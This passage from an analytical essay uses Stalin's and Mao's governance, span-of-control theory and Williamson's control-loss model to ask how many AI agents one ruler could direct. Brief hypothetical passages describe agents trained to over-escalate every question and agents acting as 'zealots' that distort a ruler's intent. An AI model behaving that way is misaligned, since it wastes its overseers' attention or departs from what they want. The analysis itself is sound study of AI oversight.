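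Broad instructions could also do damage when local officials applied them. In 1929 Stalin started a campaign against "wreckers", engineers and managers whom the party accused of sabotage. Local party organizations and police took it up so eagerly that managers in the Donbass coal region reported more than half of their specialists in prison. When production suffered, the Politburo called a halt. In January 1931 it forbade local party organizations to remove the directors of major plants without permission from Moscow, which gave the center one more kind of decision to make. Some still removed directors without permission, and the party's Central Committee was still issuing rebukes in April 1933.

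Stalin did sometimes delegate all decisions on a subject. In 1934 he empowered a commission to take any measures it thought necessary to increase the country's gold reserves. This was unusually easy to delegate, because he wanted more gold and could count it. Elsewhere he and his colleagues relied on loose priorities, above all for heavy industry and the armed forces. These priorities saved them some attention, but almost every factory could argue that it served one or the other.

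The constant changes made work harder for the people below. In December 1946 the minister for the aviation industry told a meeting that one plan would be better than twenty revisions, and the minister for electronics said that his ministry worked mostly from supplementary decrees rather than the plan. An official in that position cannot tell from last month's decisions what the ruler will want this month, so he has good reason to ask even if he does not fear punishment.

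### Mao and the central documents

To control the party's orders, Mao wrote on 19 May 1953 that documents and telegrams in the Central Committee's name could go out only after he had gone over them, and that they were otherwise invalid. The note appears in his *Selected Works* as Mao (1953), *Liu Shao-chi and Yang Shang-kun Criticized for Breach of Discipline*. Liu, now usually spelled Liu Shaoqi, was one of the most senior leaders after Mao. In the note, Mao also complained that officials had several times issued resolutions from Central Committee meetings without showing them to him. He ordered a check of everything sent between 1 August 1952 and 5 May 1953, except documents issued while he was on tour or ill.

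The exception shows the practical difficulty. Mao was often away, and the party could not stop issuing orders whenever he was.

Lieberthal (1978), in *Central Documents and Politburo Politics in China*, studied the numbered documents through which the party's leaders instructed the rest of the country. They were officially the work of the Central Committee, but the Politburo, a smaller group of its members, or Mao alone adopted most of them. They ranged from a charter for the rural communes to a 1960 directive on fishing during the spring high water. Perhaps a majority contained no decision and passed on reports or examples for officials to study. A ruler who insisted on seeing every document therefore had to read many that did not need his attention.

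Mao's rule applied only to the central documents. The State Council, China's cabinet, had its own series, usually far longer, and so did every ministry and the army's leadership. Lieberthal points out that Mao's control of the central documents gave other leaders a reason to manipulate them or to send their instructions another way. Most Politburo members also headed another organization and could use its series. In later years, the radical Gang of Four distributed papers through personal contacts when it could not get Mao's backing. Lieberthal found some evidence that the importance of the central documents depended on which organization was dominant at the time, but too little to be sure.

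Vetoing documents takes a ruler much less time than allocating cars and tractors. A veto can stop an order he dislikes, but only if the order is sent to him for approval. It does little to ensure that anyone carries out the orders he approves.

### Withdrawal and intervention

Mao left much of the daily running of the country to others. In Lieberthal's account, the government under Zhou Enlai played its largest role from 1953 to 1957, the party organization under Liu largely ran the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, and the army under Lin Biao took over much of the work after the worst disorder of the late 1960s. Mao gave up the post of head of state to Liu in 1959 and spent long periods away from Beijing.

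Then Mao would step in. In the summer of 1959, leaders meeting at Lushan had begun to correct the excesses of the Great Leap when Mao turned on the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had criticized it, and the corrections largely stopped. In 1962 Mao brought class struggle back to the centre of party policy. In 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution, a purge of supposed enemies inside the party, which soon destroyed Liu.

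This pattern takes far fewer hours than Stalin's did. In principle, it is a reasonable use of a ruler's limited attention, because the ruler leaves routine matters alone and steps in only when something has gone badly wrong. But it works only if the ruler can find out what has gone wrong. It also leaves the people in charge of routine work guessing when the next intervention will come and what it will be about.

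### What reached Mao

*Information, Decision-Making and China's "Great Cultural Revolution"* (Schoenhals, 2006) describes three channels that Mao mainly relied on for information by the mid-1960s. The first was a system of regular reports, set up in 1948, in which each level of the party, government and army told the level above what it was doing. The second was a set of classified bulletins with names like *Internal Reference*, which many ordinary newspaper reporters also wrote for. The third was private and unofficial sources, which Mao was fond of. Children who grew up in the leaders' compound remembered him greeting their parents by asking whether there was any news.

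The regular reports were often false, and the Great Leap Forward is the most notorious example. In 1958 the party promised a huge increase in farm and factory output. Local officials competed to report record crops, and the government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for that year. In August 1959 it cut the figure to 250 million, and later official statistics put it at about 200 million, just over half the amount first announced. The state took grain from the villages based on such inflated figures, which helped to cause a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

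Hu Qiaomu, who had been Mao's ghostwriter, later said that the centre had based its assessments in those years on reports from many localities, which the archives still held. Hu was defending a leadership that bore much of the blame, so it suited him to share it with local officials. But he also described the causes as mutual. The centre demanded spectacular results, officials reported them, and the centre took the reports as proof that it could demand more. At Lushan the leaders had just seen a minister punished for bringing bad news.

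By 1964 Liu Shaoqi had stopped believing the reports. In a speech quoted by Schoenhals, he said that officials at the province, prefecture, county and commune levels all claimed to know the true situation but did not. The village party branch did know, he said, but would lie to a visitor from Beijing. If Liu was right, even visiting the villages was an unreliable check, and it was also very slow. China had hundreds of thousands of production brigades, the units into which the communes divided their villages. A leader who visited one every day for twenty years would have seen about 7,300.

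A single false report could matter, as it did in Qinghai province in 1967. Zhao Yongfu, a deputy military commander there, reported to Beijing that civilian protesters occupying a newspaper office had rifles. Soldiers under his command then retook the office, killing 169 people and wounding 178. Zhou Enlai told an inquiry that March that investigators had found no rifles. Leaders in Beijing learned the truth only after the killings, when a survivor's letter helped bring the matter to their attention.

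Fear of blame largely explains why Stalin's officials referred too many questions upward and why Mao's officials overstated their results. It was safe for subordinates to pass a decision up when they could. But when the ruler had already set a target and wanted only results, the safe course was to report success.

### Xi Jinping's leading small groups

Later Chinese leaders have used committees to bring some order to this. A leading small group brings together senior officials from several ministries and party departments to settle policy that none of them controls alone. The party created the first in 1958. Xi Jinping, who became party leader in 2012, added new ones and chaired many himself, including those for economic reform, foreign affairs and internet security. In 2018 the party turned several of them into permanent commissions. Such a group can reduce the demands on a ruler's attention,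 since the ministries argue with one another and the group's office drafts a single proposal. But the chair still has to attend meetings and read the papers, and the officials who write the agenda gain influence over what the ruler considers. Chinese leaders have complained in public about officials who do nothing for fear of making a mistake. The groups have apparently not ended this, although Xi's campaign against corruption gave officials other reasons to be careful.

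### Would AI subordinates pass everything up?

The dictator's curse depends partly on fear. An AI agent need not fear prison or the loss of a career, so it could be a much better subordinate than Kaganovich. But developers often train AI agents to check with a person before doing something risky or hard to undo, so the agents may also send questions upward.

Suppose that a subordinate has to choose between deciding and asking. Let *p* be the chance that the ruler would want a different decision, *L* the harm that a wrong decision would do to the ruler's aims, and *c* the value of the attention that a question uses up. A subordinate who cared only about the ruler's aims, and who knew that asking would get the right answer, would ask when

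*p* × *L* > *c*.

Stalin's officials weighed the blame they might suffer against the trouble of writing a letter. Writing was little trouble for them, and it was Stalin who had to spend time on the letters, so they asked him about almost everything. An AI agent could in principle weigh how much a decision matters to the ruler against how much of the ruler's attention it would take. It could decide by itself who gets three cars, and ask before it cut off a region's grain.

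Training is one of two things that could bring the curse back. If trainers penalize the agents for every wrong guess but never for asking a question, the agents will probably learn to ask about nearly everything, as frightened officials do. The overload would then be far worse than Stalin's. A million agents that each asked one question a month would produce about 33,000 questions a day, while a ruler freed from meetings with subordinates could answer about 75. The trainers could penalize questions too, but then the agents would settle more matters in ways that the ruler would have reversed.

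The other is the ruler's behaviour, which replacing the workforce would not change. Stalin kept *p* high by avoiding rules, revising plans and overturning decisions he had told others to make. A perfectly loyal AI deputy that had studied all his letters might have guessed his wishes better than Kaganovich could. It would still have struggled in the autumn of 1933, when Stalin told his colleagues to decide for themselves and then objected to their decision about tractors.

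## How many subordinates or machines one person can direct

The number of subordinates one person can direct depends largely on how much time each of them needs. Stalin's officials asked him about so much partly because they were afraid, but even a fearless and capable subordinate takes up some of a superior's time. Writers on armies and firms long looked for a single number for every superior. Robotics researchers later tried to calculate the limit from the time each machine needs, and a few recent studies have counted how many AI agents people run at once.

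### Hamilton and Graicunas

The British general Ian Hamilton wrote in 1921 that the average brain can effectively handle "from three to six other brains". He thought two deputies would leave a boss without enough to do, three would keep the boss fairly busy, and six would fill a ten-hour day for most people. He told of a politician who took charge of munitions, gave 17 subordinates direct access to himself and nearly died of overwork. Hamilton recommended groups of about three near the top of an organization and about six near the bottom, where each subordinate has less responsibility.

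The management consultant Graicunas (1937), in *Relationship in Organization*, quoted Hamilton and tried to support the rule with arithmetic. Graicunas argued that supervisors underestimate their load because they count only the people who report to them. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he has two relationships from dealing with each of them alone. Each behaves differently when the other is in the room, which adds two more. Tom must also consider what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick, which brings the total to six.

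With *n* subordinates there are *n* single relationships and *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships between one subordinate and another. Each subordinate can also meet the superior together with any combination of the others. There are 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> − 1 such combinations, so there are *n*(2<sup>*n*−1</sup> − 1) group relationships. Adding all three gives

*n*(2<sup>*n*−1</sup> + *n* − 1).

Graicunas counted 44 relationships for four subordinates, 100 for five, 1,080 for eight and 24,708 for twelve. He concluded that a superior should have at most five direct subordinates, and most probably only four.

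The formula counts relationships that could exist, which is a poor measure of work. A minister with eight officials does not deal with 1,080 relationships, because most of the possible groups never meet. The total also depends on the method of counting. Graicunas gave a second version that counts each pair or group only once, which produces 41 for five subordinates instead of 100. The argument for the limit is circular, because it assumes that one supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the figures for four subordinates.

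Graicunas made an exception for subordinates whose tasks do not affect one another, since cross and group relationships then add little work. This exception has held up better than his formula. The general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. A ruler whose AI agents all worked on separate problems would have only one relationship with each. Ministries are harder to separate, because a cut to one ministry's budget can leave another's border guards without fuel.

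Later writers on management generally expected wider spans where subordinates do similar work, are well trained and produce results that are easy to measure. Each condition reduces the time a superior must spend on each subordinate. One instruction can serve everybody who does the same job, trained people ask fewer questions, and measurable results are quick to check. Copies of one AI model have identical training, so they should meet the first two conditions, but how easily their results can be measured depends mostly on the task.

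### Simon's objection

When each superior directs fewer people, an organization needs more levels of supervisors. Simon (1946) pointed out in *The Proverbs of Administration* that the usual advice to keep spans narrow therefore contradicts the common advice to keep the number of levels small.

His example was a small health department. In one version, all eleven employees report to the health officer, who has to handle details of clinic treatment because some staff lack technical training. A consultant might sensibly propose adding a chief inspector and a head nurse to take over the details. In the other version, the department already has these posts, and a consultant might just as sensibly propose abolishing them, because approvals take too long and some of the best-trained staff spend their time on administration. Nine people would then report directly to the health officer.

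In a large organization with a narrow span, a matter that concerns two units has to go up to a superior they share, and the decision has to come back down. A wide span shortens this route but weakens the superior's control over each subordinate. Simon noted that advocates of narrow spans had proposed three, five and even eleven as the right number without explaining how they chose it. Choosing well would require knowing how much time an extra subordinate takes up and how much harm an extra layer does, and the management rules of the 1940s included neither estimate.

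### Superiors who handle only the exceptions

In a model published in 2000, the economist Luis Garicano proposed a way to work out how much of a superior's time each subordinate takes. Subordinates learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to a superior who has learned to solve rarer ones. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) summarizes the model as a trade-off between the cost of acquiring knowledge and the cost of passing problems up, which determines both the span and the number of layers.

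In a simple version, each subordinate meets *m* problems a day and passes up a share *q* of them. The superior spends *h* hours on each and has *T* hours a day for this work. The span is then

*T* / (*m* × *q* × *h*).

Suppose a superior has six hours a day for problems that subordinates pass up, and spends 15 minutes on each. If every subordinate meets ten problems a day and passes up 5 percent of them, the superior can direct 48 people. If better training cuts that share to 1 percent, the superior can direct 240.

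AI could greatly reduce *q*, because developers can copy what one AI agent has learned to all the others. But *h* may rise. Banerjee and Singh warn that AI systems may process routine information efficiently but still fail on new kinds of exception, and those are the problems that would reach the top. If each took an hour instead of 15 minutes, the superior with the 1 percent share could direct only 60 agents, not many more than the original 48. Banerjee and Singh also cite a model by Xu and colleagues in which the span does not grow steadily as generative AI improves. According to Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, it first shrinks and then widens.

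Garicano's model assumes that subordinates pass up only the problems they cannot solve. Stalin's *q* was far higher than his subordinates' knowledge required because they also passed up decisions they were afraid to make.

### Fan-out: how many robots one operator can run

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can control at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to its best. Then

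fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a machine can run unattended for 30 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one operator can attend to ten others like it while it runs, for a total of 11 machines.

This is an upper limit, and it holds only for identical machines that work independently. Operators also need time to work out what a machine has been doing since they last looked. If that adds two minutes to each visit, the fan-out falls from 11 to 7. The result also depends on the operator's standards, because a machine held to a stricter standard needs help sooner. A ruler with what Simon calls a lower aspiration level can therefore direct more subordinates.

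*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested a similar equation with simulated robots searching a maze. Each player had 18 robots and had to find ten targets. With robots that stopped at the first obstacle, the fan-out, or number of robots one player kept busy at once, was about 1.5. It rose to 2.9 with robots that could bounce off obstacles and to 5.1 with robots that planned a route around nearby obstacles. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the planning robots reached 9.1. More capable robots allowed each person to direct more of them, but even in the easier maze players kept only about half of their 18 robots busy.

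Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it reached its goal or got stuck. This consistently gave too high a figure, because players often stepped in before a robot reached a dead end and gave short, safe goals to robots they did not trust. A ruler who distrusted an AI agent would probably do the same, so even an agent that could work alone for a month would save the ruler little time.

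When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times as fast, the fan-out also fell, from 4.4 to 1.6, because the robots ran into trouble sooner. Total movement, estimated as speed times the number of active robots, rose by only about 80 percent. AI agents work much faster than people, and one that does a month's work in a day may also reach a month's worth of difficult choices in that day.

Olsen and Wood's interaction time includes choosing which robot to attend to, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps probably take longer as the number of robots grows, but the basic equation doesn't account for this. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) offer a newer model that they describe as more accurate than those based on neglect time.

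### One commander and a hundred vehicles

Field trials for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reached much larger numbers. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes a system designed to let one person deploy and monitor up to 250 air and ground vehicles in a city. The final exercise, in a mock town, involved more than 100 vehicles, according to Oregon State University. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

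For 100 subordinates, Graicunas's formula gives about 6 × 10<sup>31</sup> relationships, so it cannot describe this commander's job. The software worked out what each vehicle should do, and the commander drove none of them. Adams, one of the researchers, compared the commander's role to that of a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

The commander had authority over 100 vehicles but chose among a much smaller number of plays, so the commander's span was 100 only if one counts vehicles. A ruler could direct AI agents in the same way if somebody had already designed plays that suited the situation. This is easier for searching a building than for running a health service, where one order can affect many ministries and people disagree about what counts as success.

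### People who run several AI agents

Software developers are the best-studied group of people who direct several AI agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research organization who regularly do this. They most commonly ran three sessions at a time. Their personal maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one person who had given small, isolated problems to 20 cloud sessions.

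All 14 reported that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. Some returned to a session to find that the agent had been waiting for an answer, and one could not remember or find the instructions for an earlier session. Eleven divided the work so that the agents would not touch one another's output, an example of Graicunas's exception. One who had let tasks overlap spent more time reconciling the results than it would have taken to do the tasks in sequence.

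Long and colleagues gave 16 developers two sets of six short programming tasks, with 20 minutes for each set. With ordinary tools, the developers ran an average of 2.31 agents at once at their busiest. With a planning tool and a dashboard that showed which agent needed attention, the average rose to 3.25, and the developers completed tasks 63 percent faster. But they did not report significantly more control over the agents or significantly more success in redirecting them. The developers did not have to review the code, and they could probably have handled fewer agents if they had supervised them carefully. On the other hand, they had little use for a large team of agents with only six short tasks to complete.

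In everyday use, most people also run only a few agents at once. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, a software vendor's report, covers 30 days of use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In that period, 84 percent of users never ran more than two agents at once, 11.4 percent reached three, and 4.7 percent reached four or more. OpenAI's staff run more agents. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioner's account of the company's data on its coding tool Codex, 28.6 percent of them regularly oversee five or more, and only 10.7 percent oversee just one.

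These figures don't establish a limit on human attention. Many users may not need a fifth agent or may not want to pay for one, and OpenAI's staff have unusual skill and access. The difference between the two groups suggests that practice and tools matter, and that the number of agents a typical user directs could still rise a good deal.

People already direct this many agents only by leaving most of their output unread. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents writing 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. Reading everything a single agent writes would take six to nine times as long as the agent took to write it.

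The fan-out formula also assumes that agents need help one at a time, but two may need it at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who answers at most one question per period. In its opening example, one of two coding agents is building a daily sales report and asks which time zone defines a business day. If the agent could have worked this out itself, its question may delay one from the other agent that perhaps only the person can answer. So the number of agents one person can direct depends partly on whether each agent takes account of what the others need.

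### A minimum human cost for each subordinate

If AI keeps improving, the time each subordinate needs could fall towards zero or stop at some minimum. Farach's model shows how different the results would be. He first published it in February 2026 and added the minimum in a September revision. Each subordinate takes up a share *c* of a manager's time, so the manager can direct 1/*c* subordinates. AI cuts the routine part of *c*, but a part *f* remains for consequential decisions that nobody can easily test beforehand. Farach's example is a newspaper editor, who could leave short routine items to AI but would still have to judge whether to publish a disputed story.

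Farach writes the cost as

*c* = *f* + (*c*<sub>0</sub> − *f*) / (1 + *γK*),

where *c*<sub>0</sub> is the cost without AI, *K* is the amount of AI and *γ* is how effectively it cuts routine work. As *K* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the span approaches 1/*f*. With two of his illustrative values, *c*<sub>0</sub> = 0.3 and *f* = 0.06, a manager starts with just over three subordinates. The span rises to about 12 when *γK* is 9 and about 16 when it is 99, and it never passes 16.7. If *f* were zero, the span would be about 33 and 333 at the same two points, and it would go on growing without limit.

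Only time that the ruler must spend on every subordinate has this effect. For instance, if diplomacy took up half of a ruler's time, the largest possible span would halve, but there would still be no ceiling if *f* were zero.

For a ruler, *f* is more useful when expressed in hours. We estimated earlier that a ruler who no longer meets human subordinates would have 2,200 hours a year for decisions. If each AI deputy needed an hour a week for fifty weeks a year, the ruler could direct 44 of them.

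### Is the minimum ever zero?

Farach assumed values for *f* rather than measuring it. He built the model around human managers and workers, and he notes that applying it to people who supervise AI agents would need a separate test.

On at least one project, supervising each agent took almost no human time. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, a practitioner's report from Anthropic, which makes the agents, describes how Carlini set 16 of them to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, without active human intervention, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system's kernel. Carlini still had to choose the task and set up the team, but this work was mostly for the project as a whole and would not necessarily have grown with more agents.

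The task suited this approach unusually well because the agents could test whether the compiler built Linux and discard a failed attempt with little loss. Farach excludes such choices from *f* because trial and error can replace judgment when failures do little harm. A government could find comparable work in areas such as software, logistics and translation, but it cannot fully reverse the effects of going to war or closing a hospital.

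Farach cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues that tests AI models on choosing among ways to continue a piece of software or research work. On average, the models chose correctly 62.3 percent of the time when the deciding evidence had already appeared, but only 21 percent when it would emerge after substantial further work. Training and advice from earlier attempts improved results on the benchmark, so *f* may fall over time. The benchmark does not measure how well people would have chosen before they knew the outcome, so it is weak evidence that a human should make these choices.

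People can also delegate supervision to AI. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Ma (2026) studied 19 experienced developers and then examined public discussions among other developers. Those in the discussions put much of their effort into planning, gave some of the supervision to other agents, and turned recurring guidance into reusable instructions. Reusable guidance reduces *f* because one decision then covers many cases, whereas a supervising agent reduces the time a person spends on each worker by adding a layer.

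For a ruler, a tiny *f* would be almost as good as zero. The 2,200 hours allow 26,400 five-minute decisions a year. If every agent raised one question a week for the ruler to settle, the ruler could direct 528 agents. If only one agent in a thousand raised such a question each year, the limit would be 26.4 million. The claim that AI lets one person direct a state depends on something like the second figure, which is plausible where goals are clear and stable. It also requires the agents to recognize the rare question that the ruler would want to decide.

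### Layers for a million agents

Farach gives a formula for the number of layers that *N* workers need when each superior directs *S* subordinates: log *N* / log *S*, rounded up. With a span of 7, the seventh layer below the ruler can hold at most 823,543 agents, so a million agents need eight layers. With a span of 50, the third layer can hold 125,000 agents and the fourth can hold more than six million, so four layers are enough. The table counts the million agents themselves as the bottom layer.

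| Span at every level | Where the figure comes from | Layers below the ruler | Supervisors in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Graicunas's preferred limit | 10 | 333,000 |
| 7 | Just above Hamilton's upper figure | 8 | 167,000 |
| 11 | The fan-out example | 6 | 100,000 |
| 50 | Subordinates who each need 44 hours a year | 4 | 20,400 |
| 200 | The highest limit in Farach's illustrations | 3 | 5,000 |

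Raising the span from 7 to 50 removes four layers, while raising it from 50 to 200 removes only one. Fewer layers would ease the problem Simon described. If two agents at the bottom have no common superior except the ruler, a dispute between them climbs eight steps with a span of 7 and four with a span of 50. The ruler's intent also has fewer chances to get lost on the way down. Farach cites a study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 American public companies, which had fewer management layers after they adopted AI. This fits with wider spans, but it does not show how small *f* can become.

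Keren and Levhari (1979), in *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, calculated the spans that minimize the combined cost of wages and slow decisions. They found that spans should widen towards the bottom, much as Hamilton had advised. The difference between levels shrinks as wages matter less, so cheap AI supervisors would weaken this reason for unequal spans. The ruler's limited time would still be a reason for a narrow span at the top.

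Suppose the ruler can direct only five AI deputies, but each deputy and each AI supervisor below them can direct 200 agents, far more than the 16 in Carlini's team. The second layer then has 1,000 agents, the third has 200,000, and the fourth has room for 40 million. The million agents would fit in four layers, only one more than if the ruler could also direct 200. But each deputy would be responsible for about 200,000 agents and would settle most of their questions without the ruler hearing about them.

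## How intent is lost between layers: Williamson's model

An order that passes through several layers of command can change even if everyone who handles it is honest. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied this effect by passing stories and drawings along a chain of people. In one chain, eighteen people redrew an owl, each working from the previous person's sketch, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. Bartlett found that people could be satisfied with their versions and believe they had left out only unimportant details.

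In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the American economist Oliver Williamson used these experiments to help explain why firms do not grow without limit. His model quantifies the loss at each layer, so it is also useful for studying states. A million AI agents would need four layers below the ruler with a span of 50, or eight with a span of 7. If each layer preserved 90 percent of what it received, about 66 percent of the ruler's intent would survive four layers and 43 percent would survive eight.

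### Tullock and Downs

Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, described the problem two years before Williamson. He called it "whispering down the lane", according to an essay on the economics website Econlib. Tullock expected errors to grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain and with the complexity of the message. He concluded that some tasks are impossible for any hierarchy, because an organization large enough to do the work would be too large to coordinate it.

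Anthony Downs's *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964) put more weight on motives. It argued that officials distort the reports they send up and interpret the orders they receive to suit themselves, their section or a favourite policy. These distortions often become "cumulative rather than self-correcting" as the number of levels rises. Leaders may then get an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions, as Mao did during the Great Leap Forward. People at the bottom may spend much of their time on work unrelated to the leaders' goals. According to Econlib, Downs later called the loss that occurs as orders pass down "authority leakage".

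Selfishness explains only part of how intent is lost. Downs described "climbers", who want promotion, and "conservers", who want a quiet life, but also "zealots", who believe in one narrow policy, and "advocates", who believe in their own organization. An AI agent might have none of a climber's ambitions but could still behave much like a zealot if it had learned to pursue one objective above all others.

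### The model

Williamson gave two reasons why an extra layer weakens control. The first, which is Bartlett's, is that reports going up and orders going down pass through one more person. The second is that the person at the top has limited attention. An executive who was already fully occupied can learn about the new parts of the organization only by giving up some detail about the old ones, and has to send each part less detailed orders. Williamson pointed out that both losses occur even if subordinates want exactly what their superior wants, and that conflicting aims make them worse.

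The model uses the following quantities:

- *n* is the number of levels, including the top executive and the production workers.
- *s* is the span of control, which is the same for every superior.
- α is the compliance fraction, the share of a superior's intent that survives each layer.
- *w* is a production worker's wage, and β is the ratio between wages at one level and the next, so a worker's immediate superior earns β*w*.
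- *P* is the price of a unit of output, and *r* is the cost of producing it apart from wages.

Each level has *s* times as many people as the one above, so there are *s*<sup>*n*−1</sup> production workers. An order passes down *n* − 1 times before it reaches them, which means that α<sup>*n*−1</sup> of their work serves the aims of the top executive. If each worker could produce one unit with nothing lost, the firm's output is

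*s*<sup>*n*−1</sup> × α<sup>*n*−1</sup> = (α*s*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

Adding up the wages at every level gives *w*(*s*<sup>*n*</sup> − β<sup>*n*</sup>)/(*s* − β). In a firm with more than a few levels, β<sup>*n*</sup> is tiny compared with *s*<sup>*n*</sup>, so the wage bill is about *w* *s*<sup>*n*</sup>/(*s* − β). The firm's profit is then

(*P* − *r*)(α*s*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> − *w* *s*<sup>*n*</sup>/(*s* − β).

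One more level multiplies the wage bill by *s* but output by only α*s*, so each worker costs the firm about as much as before but produces less of what the top executive wants. Williamson's limit on the firm's size comes entirely from α, because wages alone would not stop the firm from growing. According to Goubko and Mishin's *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, the economist Martin Beckmann had already shown in 1960 that the cost of managers rises roughly in proportion to a firm's size.

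To find the most profitable number of levels, treat *n* as a continuous quantity and set the derivative of profit to zero:

(*P* − *r*)(α*s*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> ln(α*s*) = *w* *s*<sup>*n*</sup> ln *s* / (*s* − β).

Dividing both sides by (*P* − *r*) *s*<sup>*n*−1</sup> ln(α*s*) leaves

α<sup>*n*−1</sup> = [*w*/(*P* − *r*)] × [*s*/(*s* − β)] × [ln *s* / ln(α*s*)].

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln α gives the optimum:

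*n*\* = 1 + [ln(*w*/(*P* − *r*)) + ln(*s*/(*s* − β)) + ln(ln *s* / ln(α*s*))] / ln α.

The formula makes sense only if α*s* is greater than 1. With a span of five and α below 0.2, five subordinates would do less useful work than one person working directly for the executive, so there would be no reason to add a layer.

### A worked example

Suppose that each superior directs five people and earns 1.5 times as much as each of them. A production worker earns $1, and each unit brings in $3 after costs other than wages, so *w*/(*P* − *r*) is 1/3. Each production worker costs the firm about $1.43, including a share of all the managers' pay.

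If α is 0.9, the formula gives an optimum of 7.4 levels, and seven is the best whole number. The firm then has 15,625 production workers, each of whom brings in about $1.59, and makes a profit of about $2,600. With six levels it would earn more per worker but have only 3,125 workers, and its profit would be about $1,070. With eight levels the profit per worker falls to less than a cent, and with nine the firm loses more than $53,000.

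The optimum is extremely sensitive to α:

| Compliance fraction (α) | Optimum from the formula | Best whole number of levels | Production workers | Intent that reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.7 | 4 | 125 | 51% |
| 0.90 | 7.4 | 7 | 15,625 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 14.8 | 15 | 6.1 billion | 49% |
| 0.99 | 74.2 | 74 | about 10<sup>51</sup> | 48% |

In the last row, the firm would employ more workers than there are atoms in the Earth. Even at 0.95 it would employ most of humanity. So if subordinates passed on 95 or 99 percent of what they received, something other than this kind of control loss would limit an organization's growth. A firm would run out of customers first, a limit the model leaves out by assuming that the firm can sell any quantity at the same price. A ruler would probably run out of attention. Moving from 0.90 to 0.99 is a larger gain than it looks, because it means eliminating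 nine errors in every ten.

About half of the intent reaches the bottom in every row. When the chain of command is more faithful, the firm adds layers until nearly as much is lost as before, because it keeps growing as long as growth is profitable. The point at which it stops depends mainly on wages and prices.

If AI cut wages to a tenth of their former level while α stayed at 0.9, the best number of levels would rise from 7 to 29, and only about 5 percent of the top executive's intent would reach the bottom. Workers would be so cheap that the firm could profit from them even with 95 percent of their effort wasted. A ruler with cheap AI agents could likewise afford an enormous state that did very little of what he or she wanted. Supervisors' pay has much less effect on the best number of levels. If AI supervisors cost no more than AI workers, so that β is 1, the original optimum rises only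 from 7 levels to 9.

### Different losses at different layers

Williamson's simplest version uses one α for the whole organization, but he also considered one in which α depends on the span. A superior with more subordinates has less time to explain things to each, so widening the span lowers α at each layer while reducing the number of layers. For the million AI agents, a structure with eight layers and an α of 0.95 preserves about 66 percent of the ruler's intent. A structure with four layers preserves the same share with an α of about 0.90. The flatter structure therefore preserves more intent even if each superior is noticeably worse at getting orders across, as long as the loss per layer is less than about double that of the taller structure.

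Losses can also be larger at some layers than at others. The position of the worst misunderstanding makes no difference to a worker at the end of the chain, because the fractions multiply to the same result. But a mistake by one of five deputies affects a fifth of the state, while a mistake by a supervisor at the bottom affects only a handful of workers, so a ruler who can check only a few people should presumably start with the deputies. In Goubko and Mishin's own model, a firm's growth has a limit if control loss increases towards the top, and may have none if it decreases. They found that reasonable parameter values could produce either result.

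The loss also depends on the kind of order. Answers from 2,363 people in 215 departments suggest that control through results, such as sales figures or output, passes through three levels of an organization with relatively little loss. Control over how people behave at work showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depends on local conditions. This fits Stalin's experience with gold, which he could safely leave to a commission because he could count it. An instruction to treat patients kindly would have a much lower α than an instruction to treat a thousand of them.

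The model also adds up everyone's work, so a firm that loses 10 percent of its intent loses 10 percent of its output. Goubko and Mishin assume instead that every worker supplies an essential part, which means the least productive worker determines the whole firm's output. Some government work is like this. If guards at one border crossing ignore an order to close it, closing the others may achieve very little.

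Williamson treats every departure from a superior's intent as waste, but subordinates sometimes know better. An official who quietly ignored an inflated grain quota in 1959 might have served Mao's interests better than one who met it.

### Errors that someone corrects

Williamson assumed that losses accumulate and nobody corrects them. If 90 percent of an order survives one layer and 95 percent of that survives the next, 85.5 percent is left. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller objected in 1980 that monitoring can correct errors along the way, and concluded that a firm could grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient.

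A small addition to the model shows how much depends on this. If checkers catch and correct a share *d* of the errors at each layer, the compliance fraction rises from α to

α + *d*(1 − α).

Catching half the errors would raise 0.9 to 0.95, and catching nine in ten would raise it to 0.99. In the worked example, the best number of levels would rise from 7 to 15 in the first case and to 74 in the second.

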